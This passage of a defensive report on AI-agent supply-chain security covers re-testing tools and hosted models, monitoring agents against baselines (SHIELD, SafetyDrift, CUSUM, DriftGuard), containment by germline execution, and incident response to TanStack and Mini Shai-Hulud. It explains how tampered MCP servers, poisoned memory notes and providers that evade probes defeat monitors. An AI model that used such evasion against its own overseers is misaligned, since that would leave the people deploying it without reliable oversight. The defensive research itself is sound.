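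A tool with memory can answer the same probes differently even if nobody has altered it. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that adds to a running total on every call. When they repeated the probes in the same session, the genuine tool's answers differed from the recorded ones every time, and ProbeID always abstained. Starting a fresh copy for each test solved this, and ProbeID then distinguished the genuine counter from an altered one in all 30 trials. A company can do the same with a server on its own machines, but it usually can't reset one that somebody else runs. Tools that send messages or change records also need a test environment, so that the probes don't send real emails or change real records.

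If an attacker already controls the tool when the company records the answers, ProbeID will accept the attacker's version and may refuse the repaired one. This risk returns with every legitimate update that changes the answers, because the company must record them again and trust the new version when it does so.

### Has somebody swapped the model?

The same idea applies to the model behind an agent. Many companies reach models through a reseller or hosting service, which could save money by substituting a cheaper model. A model often gives different answers to the same question, so these tests compare how often each answer appears.

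*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested whether text from a hosted model differed from a trusted copy's text more than texts from the same source differed from each other. With about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compressing the model, 77.4% of the time. It found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 produced different output from the versions Meta had released. A swapped model, compression or a software error could cause such a difference.

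Later work paid more attention to providers who try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warned that a provider could recognise test questions, or mix answers from the genuine model with those from a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls the mixing "dilution" and tries to estimate the share of requests that go to the substitute. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) argues against specially constructed questions, because a provider could spot them and send them to the genuine model. Its own test works with ordinary prompts, but according to *DiFR* (2025), the tester needs a local copy of the model and typically draws 100 answers from it for each prompt.

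Model substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model offerings from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. They add that a pass doesn't show which model will serve later requests, because a reseller can switch models at any time.

The tests have become cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so their choices work as a fingerprint. The researchers put each of five questions to the model 50 times and compare the counts of its answers with stored counts. For the four models whose costs they examined, a test cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time.

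That accuracy applies when the settings are the same. Miao and colleagues also changed the settings while keeping the same model. For GPT-6 Sol, every large change, such as adding a persona to the standing instructions, made the test fail in all 100 trials. Someone checking for a swapped model would call these false alarms, but a user who expected no added instructions might want to know about the change.

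*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce such alarms by checking which tool a model chooses when several would do the same job. The test told apart all 630 pairs of models. When standing instructions were added to five small models, it raised a false alarm in one of 15 trials, compared with ten for the test by Gao and colleagues and eight for the rank-based test. The gap is large, though 15 trials are too few to give a precise rate.

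Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one's tool choices. The smaller model passed on the probes used in its training but failed on new ones, so they recommend regularly writing new, private probes. Dilution was harder to detect, and a service that sent half its requests to the cheaper model passed in both pairs of models they tried.

None of these tests would reveal a proxy like the one in the AgentSmith attack if it only copied the traffic, because the answers would still come from the genuine model.

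## Monitoring a deployed agent against its baseline

As well as re-testing components, a company can watch what its agents do in ordinary work. This passive monitoring gives an attacker no test to recognise, and it can reveal side effects that recorded test answers miss. But a monitor can only detect that an agent's behaviour differs from its baseline, and someone then has to find out why.

### What to record

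For the invoice skill, a company could keep these records:

| Record | A change it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Tool calls and their order | An email sent between reading an invoice and reporting the total |
| Arguments of each call | A customer list attached to an upload |
| Files opened and written | A script that starts reading stored passwords |
| Network destinations and amounts sent | A second copy of each invoice going to another server |
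| Answers from each tool | Altered bank details |
| Versions of the model, skill, packages and settings | An innocent reason for any of the above |

What the company can detect depends on where it collects these records. A log of the agent's calls would not have shown postmark-mcp's extra recipient, because the tool added it after the call. A connection that a script opens by itself can be recorded only by the operating system or the network.

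*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) recommends also logging the source and a digest of each document an agent retrieves. That record would have revealed AIR's replacement of the setup page.

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested how much detail a monitor needs, using finished sessions from a benchmark of 80 tasks. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors given only tool names, answer lengths and a short code computed from the arguments scored about 0.64. Those given the text of the arguments and answers scored at least 0.89, and the best reached 0.975.

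A company that logs only which tools ran therefore loses most of the useful evidence. But a full log of the invoice skill's work contains every supplier's bank details, so the company has to protect the log as carefully as the invoices.

### Baselines, scores and thresholds

The simplest baseline is a list of what the agent normally does. If the invoice skill contacted only one address throughout March, the monitor can raise an alarm when it contacts another. Most behaviour varies too much for a list, so monitors usually summarise many uncompromised sessions as numbers and measure how far new sessions differ from them.

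Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, describe a method of this kind for banks. It converts the reasoning that an agent writes before each action into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average vector of at least 500 approved samples, for the riskiest agents, is the fixed baseline g. The average of the latest 100 samples from live use is p. The drift score is

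D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

which is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

To set the alarm threshold, the method draws 500 and then 100 samples at random from the approved set, computes D, and repeats this 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that 5% of these scores exceed. The sample sizes have to match those in live use, because an average of 100 samples varies more than an average of 500. When Narayanan and Nagaraj instead set the threshold by comparing two halves of the approved set, an uncompromised agent's score exceeded it about 90% of the time.

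A score up to 1.5 times the threshold triggers a human review. A higher score, or a flag that nobody resolves in time, suspends the agent. In a simulation with computer-generated vectors, the method suspended all seven altered agents and flagged none of the ten sound ones. The altered agents scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold, so the test was easy. Narayanan and Nagaraj also accept that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately show how it reached its answer.

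A fixed baseline lets the company compare the agent with behaviour that somebody approved, but it goes out of date when the company's suppliers or tasks change. A new model version can make it meaningless immediately, so under this method the company suspends the agent after every model change until it has built a new baseline. Like newly recorded answers, the new baseline will include the effects of any tampering that has already happened.

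A rolling baseline, such as the average of the last 30 days, adapts automatically to new suppliers, but also to attacks. After a month of copied invoices, the copying is part of the baseline, and an attacker who increases the theft slowly may never depart far from the recent average. A company can compare new sessions with a fixed baseline as well, since a gradual change may show up only there.

### TrustShiftProbe

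An MCP server can behave well for part of a session and then change. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, built a benchmark around this attack. If rₜ is the honest answer to call number t, the server returns

rₜ when t < N, and A(rₜ) when t ≥ N

where A is an alteration and N is the call at which the server turns hostile.

The benchmark has 360 tasks, ten for each of nine kinds of alteration in each of four areas (financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and software repositories). The researchers ran them with six models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash), none of which is a current flagship, and allowed 15 tool calls per session. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's final answer adopted the server's altered value, and excluded sessions in which the agent never received an altered answer.

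Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 69.5% of sessions, ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the success rate to the trust that the server builds while it is benign. But they report no results for a server that is malicious from the first call, so the experiment doesn't show how much the benign phase affects the agent.

The honest phase certainly affects the monitor, because it supplies the baseline. The researchers' monitor, SHIELD, sits between the agent and the server and learns from the early answers in each session. It needs no list of correct answers. It checks each later answer in up to three stages:

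1. A structural check looks for suspicious field names, missing fields, and empty answers where earlier ones had content.
2. A statistical check looks for numbers far outside the earlier range, added or removed fields, and an unusual number of records.
3. A language model compares the answer with an earlier one and with the task.

If a flag is serious enough, SHIELD withholds the answer and sends the agent an error message. The main results rely on the first two stages. With SHIELD, the mean success rate fell to 42.7%. The table shows simple averages over the six models, along with the share of honest calls that SHIELD wrongly flagged.

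| Variant | What the altered server does | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD | False alarms per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service denial | Returns nothing useful | 99% | 99% | 11.8% |
| Dependency hijack | Cuts answers short, as if another service had failed | 53% | 37% | 1.9% |
| Metadata omission | Removes privacy or safety markings | 91% | 42% | 1.0% |
| Partial authorisation failure | Removes limits on how the agent may use data | 94% | 37% | 1.3% |
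| Entity spoofing | Returns data about the wrong company or place | 91% | 74% | 10.1% |
| Semantic reversal | Reverses a fact, such as "pass" to "fail" | 88% | 39% | 7.6% |
| Feature drift | Alters values a little more at each call | 77% | 40% | 2.8% |
| Scope escalation | Tries to obtain secrets in one step | 9% | 7% | 10.6% |
| Lateral movement | Tries to collect secrets in small pieces | 24% | 12% | 15.5% |

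SHIELD roughly halved the success rate of attacks that left a trace in the structure or values of the answers. It did much less against entity spoofing. For example, if the invoice tool returned genuine details from another supplier's invoice, every field would be present and every value plausible.

Service denial is different because SHIELD can easily detect an empty answer after several full ones. But SHIELD has no copy of the missing data, so the task fails whether or not it raises an alarm. The alarm can still stop the agent from repeating the call endlessly, and it identifies the server responsible. To finish the task, the agent would need a second source for the same data.

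SHIELD's effect also depended on the kind of data. It cut the success rate from 70.6% to 26.8% in web browsing, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% for software repositories, whose long and varied answers make a noisier baseline. All four areas involve only reading, so the benchmark doesn't cover actions such as making payments or sending email.

The average false alarm rate of 7.7% is per call, and a session has many calls. If alarms were independent, about 70% of honest 15-call sessions would have at least one, and the monitor would withhold a genuine answer each time. In practice, alarms tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports on a different monitor whose 5% rate per call affected 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if alarms were independent. Even so, a company should ask for the rate per session before it lets a monitor block anything.

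Starting a new baseline in each session also leaves a serious gap. If a publisher releases a harmful update overnight, as with postmark-mcp, the server has already changed by the first call next morning, and SHIELD would learn the altered behaviour as normal. Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that an immediate attack could corrupt the baseline. A company could close much of this gap by keeping baselines from earlier sessions.

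### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, most of a monitor's alarms are false, as with marketplace scanners. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built SafetyDrift to predict accidental leaks, not supply-chain attacks, but its results illustrate the problem.

SafetyDrift tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". SafetyDrift uses 285 recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from each level to another in one step. It uses these estimates to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps and raises an alarm if that chance is too high.

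In 72 simulated test runs, SafetyDrift caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). Suppose a monitor with those rates watches 10,000 sessions, of which 10 are compromised:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.947 ≈ 9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.118 ≈ 1,179

The company gets about 1,190 alarms, and fewer than one in 100 is real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 200 hours. With only 34 safe runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is wide, from 5% to 27%, which means between 500 and 2,700 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

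SafetyDrift's test was easier than it looks because nearly all the violations came from two of the four task types, data handling and communication. Across all 357 recorded runs, a rule that flagged every task of those two types, without monitoring the agent, would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). SafetyDrift's results on its test set were almost the same.

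The arithmetic applies to any detector. If p is the share of sessions under attack, R the recall and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. In the paper's own tests, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one when 2% of sessions were under attack. At 0.1%, the rate in the example above, only one alarm in 250 was true.

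Precision also depends on how closely a company's benign sessions resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of that detector's alarms were true with ordinary benign sessions, compared with 3.9% with benign sessions chosen to resemble attacks.

New components make false alarms more common. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names that the detector knew from training, its false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. Detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than guessing on another. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, did generalise to a new benchmark. At a 2% attack rate, however, only 5% to 32% of its alarms would be true, depending on the model and the benchmark. The researchers also found that an attacker could reduce one trained detector's recall from 77% to 3%.

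Requiring two monitors to agree can reduce the workload. Two monitors with SafetyDrift's rates and independent errors would both flag about 139 harmless sessions in 10,000 and still catch about nine of the ten attacks. Real monitors often make the same mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

### Adding up small changes

A threshold for each day or session misses an attacker who takes a little at a time. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small departures until they become noticeable. The version in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) can be written as

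Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k), with S₀ = 0

Here xₜ is the measurement on day t, μ is its baseline average, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The test raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h, then restarts from 0.

Suppose the invoice skill normally uploads 20 megabytes a day, and the company sets k to 1 and h to 20. If an attacker starts copying another 3 megabytes a day, the sum grows by about 2 a day and the alarm goes off after about ten days, whereas a daily limit of 30 megabytes might never be reached.

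If the attacker copies only half a megabyte a day, the increase is smaller than the allowance and the sum keeps falling back towards 0. An alarm then depends on a run of unusually busy days. *Many Steps into One* (2026) corrects an earlier proof that the delay in such cases is infinite, but the delay can still be very long. With a smaller allowance, the monitor would detect the theft sooner but raise more false alarms.

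The threshold involves a similar choice, since raising it makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones. In another version of the test, each score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability after a particular change to its probability without that change. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the guarantee that, with a threshold of h = ln γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ observations. The delay before a true alarm is roughly h divided by the average score after the change.

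For one false alarm in 10,000 sessions, h is 9.2, and for one in a million it is 13.8. If each session after an attack begins adds 0.1 on average, the higher h increases the delay from about 92 sessions to 138. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore increases the delay by half, which is usually worthwhile unless each session exposes something very valuable.

The guarantee assumes that observations are independent and that the company knows what normal and altered behaviour look like. Invoices often cluster at the end of the month, so several busy days in a row may not be a sign that the agent has changed.

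Results with language models are mixed. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a learned form of CUSUM to find where a model's answer starts to contain false statements. Among the cases it caught, detection took 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false alarm rate. Detection was harder in the long conversations studied in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026). With false alarms held to 5%, the best detector in one experiment caught only 6.7% of the changes. In a later check with CUSUM and a fixed baseline, one measure did not carry over to new models and another detected few of the changes.

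### Finding the cause

Suppose the accounts agent stops querying invoices whose totals don't match. An attacker may have edited SKILL.md, but Zhang and colleagues list several innocent causes of drift, including new kinds of input, refreshed search indexes and changed settings. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) adds that an agent's program can drop information when it shortens a long conversation, without any part of the system reporting an error. The instruction to query mismatched totals might have been lost from the context this way.

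Comparing digests and version records is the cheapest first step. Since harmless updates are so common, a changed component is only weak evidence of an attack. To find out which change matters, the company can repeat the task in a test environment and reverse one change at a time:

| What to change | Cause to test |
|---|---|
| Restore the March skill and packages | An altered component |
| Use the March model, if the provider still offers it | A model update |
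| Start with an empty memory | A harmful or mistaken note |
| Supply the whole conversation instead of a summary | Lost context |
| Use invoices from March | A new workload |

If the agent starts querying totals again after one of these changes, that change is probably the cause. The company should repeat each run several times to allow for the model's normal variation. It can't restore an old version of somebody else's text-recognition service, but it can re-test the service with secret inputs.

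*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of experiment for an agent's memory, which a malicious skill may be able to write to. The paper's agents retrieve four stored notes at a time. DriftGuard goes back to the moment before an action and continues the task twice, once with the original notes and once with a suspect instruction removed from one of them. It then records whether the removal changed the next action, prevented an attack or a rule violation, or rescued a failed task. It runs this comparison three times for each note and takes the majority result.

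These replays are too slow for live use, so DriftGuard runs them in advance and trains a smaller model to predict their results. That model scores each note before the agent acts, and a larger model rewrites any note with a high score. This added about 1.5 seconds per task, while direct replays took roughly 20 times as long.

On three benchmarks, with the agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, DriftGuard found 55% to 73% of harmful notes at a 10% false alarm rate. The best general-purpose model found 40% to 56%. In one test of the full defence, DriftGuard reduced the success rate of an attack using dormant notes from 77.4% to 3.3%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 11.5% to 56.1%.

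Changing one note at a time can miss a harmful instruction that appears in two notes, because removing either note alone may change nothing. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture interactions between notes. They also set the thresholds for their defence tests with data from the same benchmarks, so a company would have to set its own thresholds.

Other monitors examine only the order of an agent's actions. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) reduces each tool call to one of four letters and studies which letters tend to follow which. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a monitor for coding agents that uses fixed rules to detect ten patterns, such as submitting a repair without testing it or repeating an action without progress. LivePlan calls a language model for advice only after a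 rule has matched, because a model that must both find and fix problems may report one that doesn't exist. It raised success rates by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points on two software-repair benchmarks.

None of LivePlan's ten patterns is an attack, but the same approach could detect a new email step in the invoice skill's work. It is fast, always gives the same result for the same sequence, and identifies the step where the behaviour changed. It doesn't show what caused the change, whereas DriftGuard's replays do. It would also miss a customer list attached to a normal upload, because the order of actions would stay the same. DriftGuard would miss that too if the list came from an altered script and no stored note was involved.

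### Tests on real sessions

None of these studies shows a monitor catching a supply-chain attack in a live deployment. TrustShiftProbe connected agents to working services, but the researchers themselves altered the answers. SafetyDrift's tasks ran in a simulated environment, and DriftGuard, LivePlan and the detectors by Zavrak and by Abbasi and colleagues were all tested on benchmarks.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) is the work closest to real use. It presents a plugin for Claude Code, tested on records of actual sessions. The plugin compares each user prompt with short descriptions of good and bad working habits, and warns the agent when the prompt is closer to the bad ones. It scored an AUROC of 0.83 against labels from a language model. It examines prompts, not the agent's actions, so it would not detect the theft of a file.

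In practice, it raised false alarms on automatic messages that Claude Code inserts into a session, because their technical wording often resembled the descriptions of bad habits. Skipping these messages cut false alarms by an estimated 80% in Wang's own sessions. A benchmark could easily leave out such messages and miss the problem.

The plugin also updates its baseline in a more controlled way than a rolling average does. Users mark alarms as right or wrong, and the plugin proposes new descriptions and weights. It accepts them automatically only if they improve its score on a fixed test set by a preset margin. Wang, whose company makes the plugin, designed this check to prevent unnoticed decline. A company could use a similar check for supply-chain monitoring, but the test set would have to include examples of tampering. Otherwise, the monitor could get worse at detecting attacks while its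 score improved.

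## Containing a bad component and removing it

Inspection, re-testing and monitoring can all miss a tampered component, so a company also needs limits that work before anyone notices a problem and a plan for removing the component afterwards.

### Limits on what a component can do

The table applies five common limits to the invoice skill.

| Limit | Setting for the invoice skill | What could still go wrong |
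|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The script can open the invoices folder and nothing else | Misuse of the invoices |
| Separate credentials | The script has its own key for the text-recognition service | Misuse of that one account |
| List of allowed destinations | The script can contact only the text-recognition service | Extra data inside a normal upload |
| Approval for irreversible actions | A person confirms each payment or deletion | Harm that the prompt doesn't show |
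| Fresh process per call | The script restarts for every invoice | Misuse of several documents within one call |

Something outside the component has to enforce these limits, because a tampered script can ignore any rule in SKILL.md. For example, Aun and colleagues describe AgentBound, a research system that runs each MCP server in a container and enforces a list of permissions for it.

Separate credentials matter because agents often keep many keys in one place. VentureBeat reports that Mini Shai-Hulud, the malware in the harmful TanStack packages, collected the files where the coding agents Claude Code and Kiro store their MCP settings. These files can contain keys for every outside service the agent uses. If the invoice skill has its own key, a thief who steals it gains access to only one account, and the company can cancel the key without interrupting other work.

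An approval prompt should show the actual request, not the component's description of it. This would not have protected TanStack's users, because the malware ran during installation, before any agent called a tool. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an advisory on the attack, suggests turning off installation scripts as a temporary precaution.

A destination list would stop the invoice script from sending a second copy of each invoice to an attacker's server, but it is much weaker against an attacker who can use a permitted service. Mini Shai-Hulud sent stolen data mainly through an encrypted messaging network, which a strict list would have blocked. However, Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) reports that the malware also sent data through GitHub's API, which almost every automated build system is allowed to contact.

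### A signed tool that leaked through an allowed address

Aun and colleagues tested this weakness on MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source program that Meta released in May 2026. It limits which files, programs and network destinations an MCP tool can use, and its strongest settings enforce these limits in the operating system's kernel.

The researchers wrote and properly signed a text-recognition tool that did its advertised job but also contained a hidden routine. An agent then used the tool in a session of six calls involving personnel, board, finance and public documents. The policy allowed the tool to contact a text-recognition service that was supposed to receive only finance documents.

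The tool leaked personnel and board data to that service in all three trials under each of MCPGuard's seven configurations. When another test program tried to connect to an unlisted server, all four configurations with kernel controls blocked it every time, as designed. MCPGuard controls where a tool may connect, but Meta does not promise that MCPGuard checks which documents a permitted request contains.

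In a larger test, a language model wrote 91 working variants of a note-reading tool that leaks data. A list of allowed destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an outside server and none of the 20 that used an allowed one. The 78% success rate depends on the mix of variants the researchers generated, so it doesn't measure what share of real attacks a list would stop.

Data can reach the wrong recipient through an allowed address in two ways. A tool that runs for a whole session can carry data from one call into the next, which starting a new process for each call prevents. A single call may also need several documents, only some of which the destination should see, and restarting the tool doesn't separate them.

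### Disposable copies

Aun and colleagues propose a remedy that they call germline execution. It doesn't try to find the hidden routine, but controls which data the tool's code receives. The company puts labels on each item of data and decides which labels each destination may receive. An item x may go to a destination d only if

ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

Here ℓ(x) is the set of labels on the item, and c(d) is the set of labels that the destination may receive.

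Suppose the invoice script runs as an MCP tool, and the agent gives it an invoice labelled "finance" and a customer list labelled "sales". The agent may see both, but the text-recognition service may receive only "finance". The call would then work like this:

1. When the company installs the tool, the agent's platform checks its signature and starts it in a confined process that never receives user data.
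2. For each call, a trusted program called the broker works out which items each recipient may see. It groups recipients with the same access.
3. The broker makes a copy of the clean process for each group. The copy for the text-recognition service gets the invoice and an empty file in place of the customer list. The copy that answers the agent gets both documents.
4. The copies have no network access, so they ask the broker to send their requests. It contacts the service only for the first copy. If the second copy makes an identical request, the broker gives it the reply that the service has already sent.
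5. The broker destroys both copies after the call.

A tampered script could still try to attach the customer list to the upload. The first copy would have no list to attach, and the broker would never deliver the second copy's request. Behavioural integrity verification and SkillDetonate would both miss this attack.

The broker forms the groups from the destinations that the publisher declares, before the tool receives any data. If it instead formed them from the destinations the tool contacted, the presence of a request could itself reveal information. In one test of that looser rule, a service recovered all 64 bits of a secret it was not supposed to receive. A dishonest publisher gains nothing by declaring extra destinations, because the company decides what each one may receive.

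Aun and colleagues prove that, for any signed tool, the requests a destination receives do not depend on the contents of items it may not see. Unlike SkillFortify's proof, this one doesn't rely on an analysis of the tool's code. It does rely on several assumptions:

- Each copy can communicate only through the broker. The proof ignores information that a tool might convey through the timing of its requests.
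- The clean process contains no user data.
- The kernel, the broker, the signature check and the company's labels are correct.
- File names and the arguments of a call are public, and secret content travels only in labelled items.
- The broker treats each reply from a destination as if it contained everything that destination may receive.

The assumption about arguments could easily fail in practice. For example, an agent might include a bank account number in an argument, or a file name might mention a confidential takeover.

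### Results and cost

The researchers wrote 51 attack cases for five MCP servers and ran each three times, giving 153 runs per defence. They planted random strings in protected documents and counted a leak when a string reached a recipient that should not have received it.

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, with sensitivity labels on the tool's answers | 108 | 70.6% |
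| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, with a fresh process per call | 15 | 9.8% |
| One disposable copy per call, holding all the data | 9 | 5.9% |
| Separate copies holding only permitted data | 0 | 0% |

Limits on files and destinations, combined with a fresh process, prevented most of the leaks. A company could therefore benefit considerably from ordinary measures before adopting anything new. In six of the 114 runs in the first row, the agent itself forwarded the data and the tool leaked nothing.

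Zero failures in 51 cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same team designed the defence and the attacks. Even if the cases were a random sample of attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The proof is stronger evidence, as long as its assumptions hold.

A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster than starting a fresh process. Most calls needed only one copy (31 of 33 in a harmless session). A call with three copies took 97 milliseconds, about the same as a fresh process. The researchers also tested four unmodified official MCP servers on a different machine, where median times rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds. All 780 calls gave the same output as before, apart from the time shown by a clock tool. These delays would hardly matter compared with the time a model takes to answer.

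### What the copies do not cover

Germline execution protects only against disclosure. A tampered tool could still return false bank details or send a harmful command, such as one to delete a record, to a service it is allowed to contact. Defending against those attacks requires re-testing and approval prompts.

It probably would not have stopped postmark-mcp either. The tool had to contact Postmark, and Postmark had to receive each email to send it. A gate that checked the recipients of every outgoing message could have caught the extra address.

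The broker can't copy a tool that runs on somebody else's server. It can only assume the worst about the tool's replies and restrict where the agent may forward them. In a test with a harmless remote tool, this rule blocked all three of the agent's attempts to publish, while ordinary labels blocked only one. The company also has to write the labels, and a wrong label can allow a leak. Tools that keep information in memory between calls need changes too, because each copy starts empty and has to use the broker to store anything that later calls will need.

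Preventing a leak doesn't necessarily reveal the bad component. When a call uses several copies, the broker can compare their requests and report a mismatch. It recorded only 12 mismatches in the 153 attack runs and none in harmless runs. A company could therefore use a tampered tool for months without losing data or learning that it should remove the tool.

### Blocking a version and revoking a key

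Once somebody has identified a harmful version, the first job is to stop new installations. TanStack began marking its 84 harmful versions as deprecated about 70 minutes after the first report. Deprecation on npm shows a warning but leaves the package available, and npm's rules prevented TanStack from withdrawing most of the versions. A company that controls its own package downloads can block harmful versions without waiting for the registry, but it needs a complete list of them, and the first public report named only 14 of the 42 affected packages.

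SkillHub, a skill marketplace, blocked downloads and command-line installation of five malicious skills but kept a warning page for each, so anyone who had already installed one could still find out what was wrong with it.

A company can also block every release until it has been public for a minimum time. OpenAI was introducing such a setting when malware reached two employees' computers that did not yet have it, according to *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). A one-day delay would have stopped TanStack's harmful versions, which a researcher reported within half an hour, but not the cloned Paperclip skills, which stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after they became harmful. Any delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so the company needs a way to make exceptions.

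Revoking a key affects everything signed with it, including genuine software. The code repositories exposed in the OpenAI incident contained signing certificates for OpenAI's applications. An attacker with the Mac certificate might have been able to distribute a fake ChatGPT application. But if OpenAI had revoked that certificate immediately, Macs might have refused to open newly downloaded copies of the genuine application.

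OpenAI therefore acted in stages. It first arranged to block further notarisation (Apple's automated check of Mac software) of anything signed with the old certificate, so that Macs would reject new fake applications by default. It also checked past notarisations for software it didn't recognise, re-signed its applications and scheduled full revocation of the certificate for 12 June, 30 days after the announcement. It found no misuse and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if any appeared.

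A company that signs its own copies of skills could follow a similar plan: stop accepting new signatures from the exposed key, re-sign the skills it has checked, and then remove the old key from its trust root. This doesn't work for unsigned skills, so the company has to block each bad copy by its digest or source.

### Finding the installed copies

Removing a listing doesn't remove the component from users' machines. After Vercel and GitHub took down the cloned Paperclip skills, users still had to delete existing copies by hand, according to TechRadar. Vercel's install count did not identify individual users, so it could not be used to warn them.

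Zenity Labs published the names of the affected repositories and packages, digests of the skill archives, and the attacker's network addresses. A company could use these to search its own machines. Names are the easiest to search for, but a search by name misses renamed copies. A search by digest finds those, but misses any copy that has been edited.

Network logs can show which machines contacted the attacker, and so where the malicious code probably ran, but only if they go back far enough. When the listings came down on 2 August, a company that kept two weeks of logs would have had no record of the first eight days after the skills became harmful.

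Zenity Labs advises companies to treat a machine as compromised if a skill's malicious code ran on it, and to investigate further if someone only installed or used the skill. If a company can't rule out that the code ran, it should change every credential the code could have reached, because an attacker can still use stolen credentials after the skill is deleted.

### Files that survive an uninstall

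Mini Shai-Hulud made removal harder by copying itself outside the package that brought it in. According to Snyk, it wrote to two folders inside a developer's project. In .claude, which contains settings for Claude Code, it added a hook that ran the malware again when the developer used Claude Code in that project. In .vscode, it added a task that ran when the developer opened the project in the editor VS Code.

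Corgea confirms that these files remain after a developer uninstalls the package, so a machine may still be compromised even if the package is no longer listed as installed. Someone also has to inspect the agent's start-up files in each project and in the user's home folder. For other malicious skills, the search should include AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and any notes that the agent keeps between sessions.

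The malware could also install a separate monitoring program that used a stolen GitHub token once a minute. If GitHub rejected the token, the program deleted the user's home folder. Snyk therefore advises people to disable this program and remove the start-up files before they change any credentials.

Corgea reports that the monitor stops by itself after 24 hours, but waiting would give the attacker another day with working credentials. If a company isn't sure it has found the monitor, it could shut down the affected machine, use a different machine to cancel the token, and then rebuild the affected one from a clean image.

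### Restoring a known version

After the clean-up, the company needs a version it has reason to trust. For TanStack, OSV recommends pinning a release from before the attack, deleting the installed packages and the lockfile, and reinstalling. The old lockfile might otherwise bring back a harmful version through an indirect dependency. However, a new lockfile can pull in recent releases of unrelated packages. Restoring a lockfile saved before the attack, if the company has one, would change less.

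The right version to restore can differ between packages. OSV dates the last good release of most affected packages to 15 March, but StepSecurity identifies a clean release of one of them from 6 May. A company that restored every package to its March version would lose some genuine fixes.

Cleanup should also cover saved build files. TanStack deleted the caches of all its repositories so that no later build could load the poisoned files. A company that monitors its agents should discard any behavioural baseline or test answers it recorded while the bad component was installed.

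### Changing exposed credentials

Coding agents make it harder to list everything an attacker may have taken. Snyk found that Mini Shai-Hulud also collected Claude Code's session histories, which can contain any password that a user pasted into a conversation or that a command printed. An affected company therefore has to search those histories as well as its usual password files.

A single missed credential can leave a company exposed, as it did at Grafana Labs. After the malware ran on its build machines on 11 May, the company changed the credentials it believed the attacker had taken, but missed one. On 14 May, an attacker used it to begin copying all of the company's code repositories. Grafana Labs received a ransom demand the next day and refused to pay.

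Grafana Labs learned of the demand on the morning of 16 May and confirmed the breach that evening. It then suspended all its GitHub applications and changed every credential the attacker might have reached, not just those it knew were stolen. It finished late on 17 May, more than six days after the malware first ran. The company has since moved to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, so an overlooked credential should expire before an attacker can use it for long.
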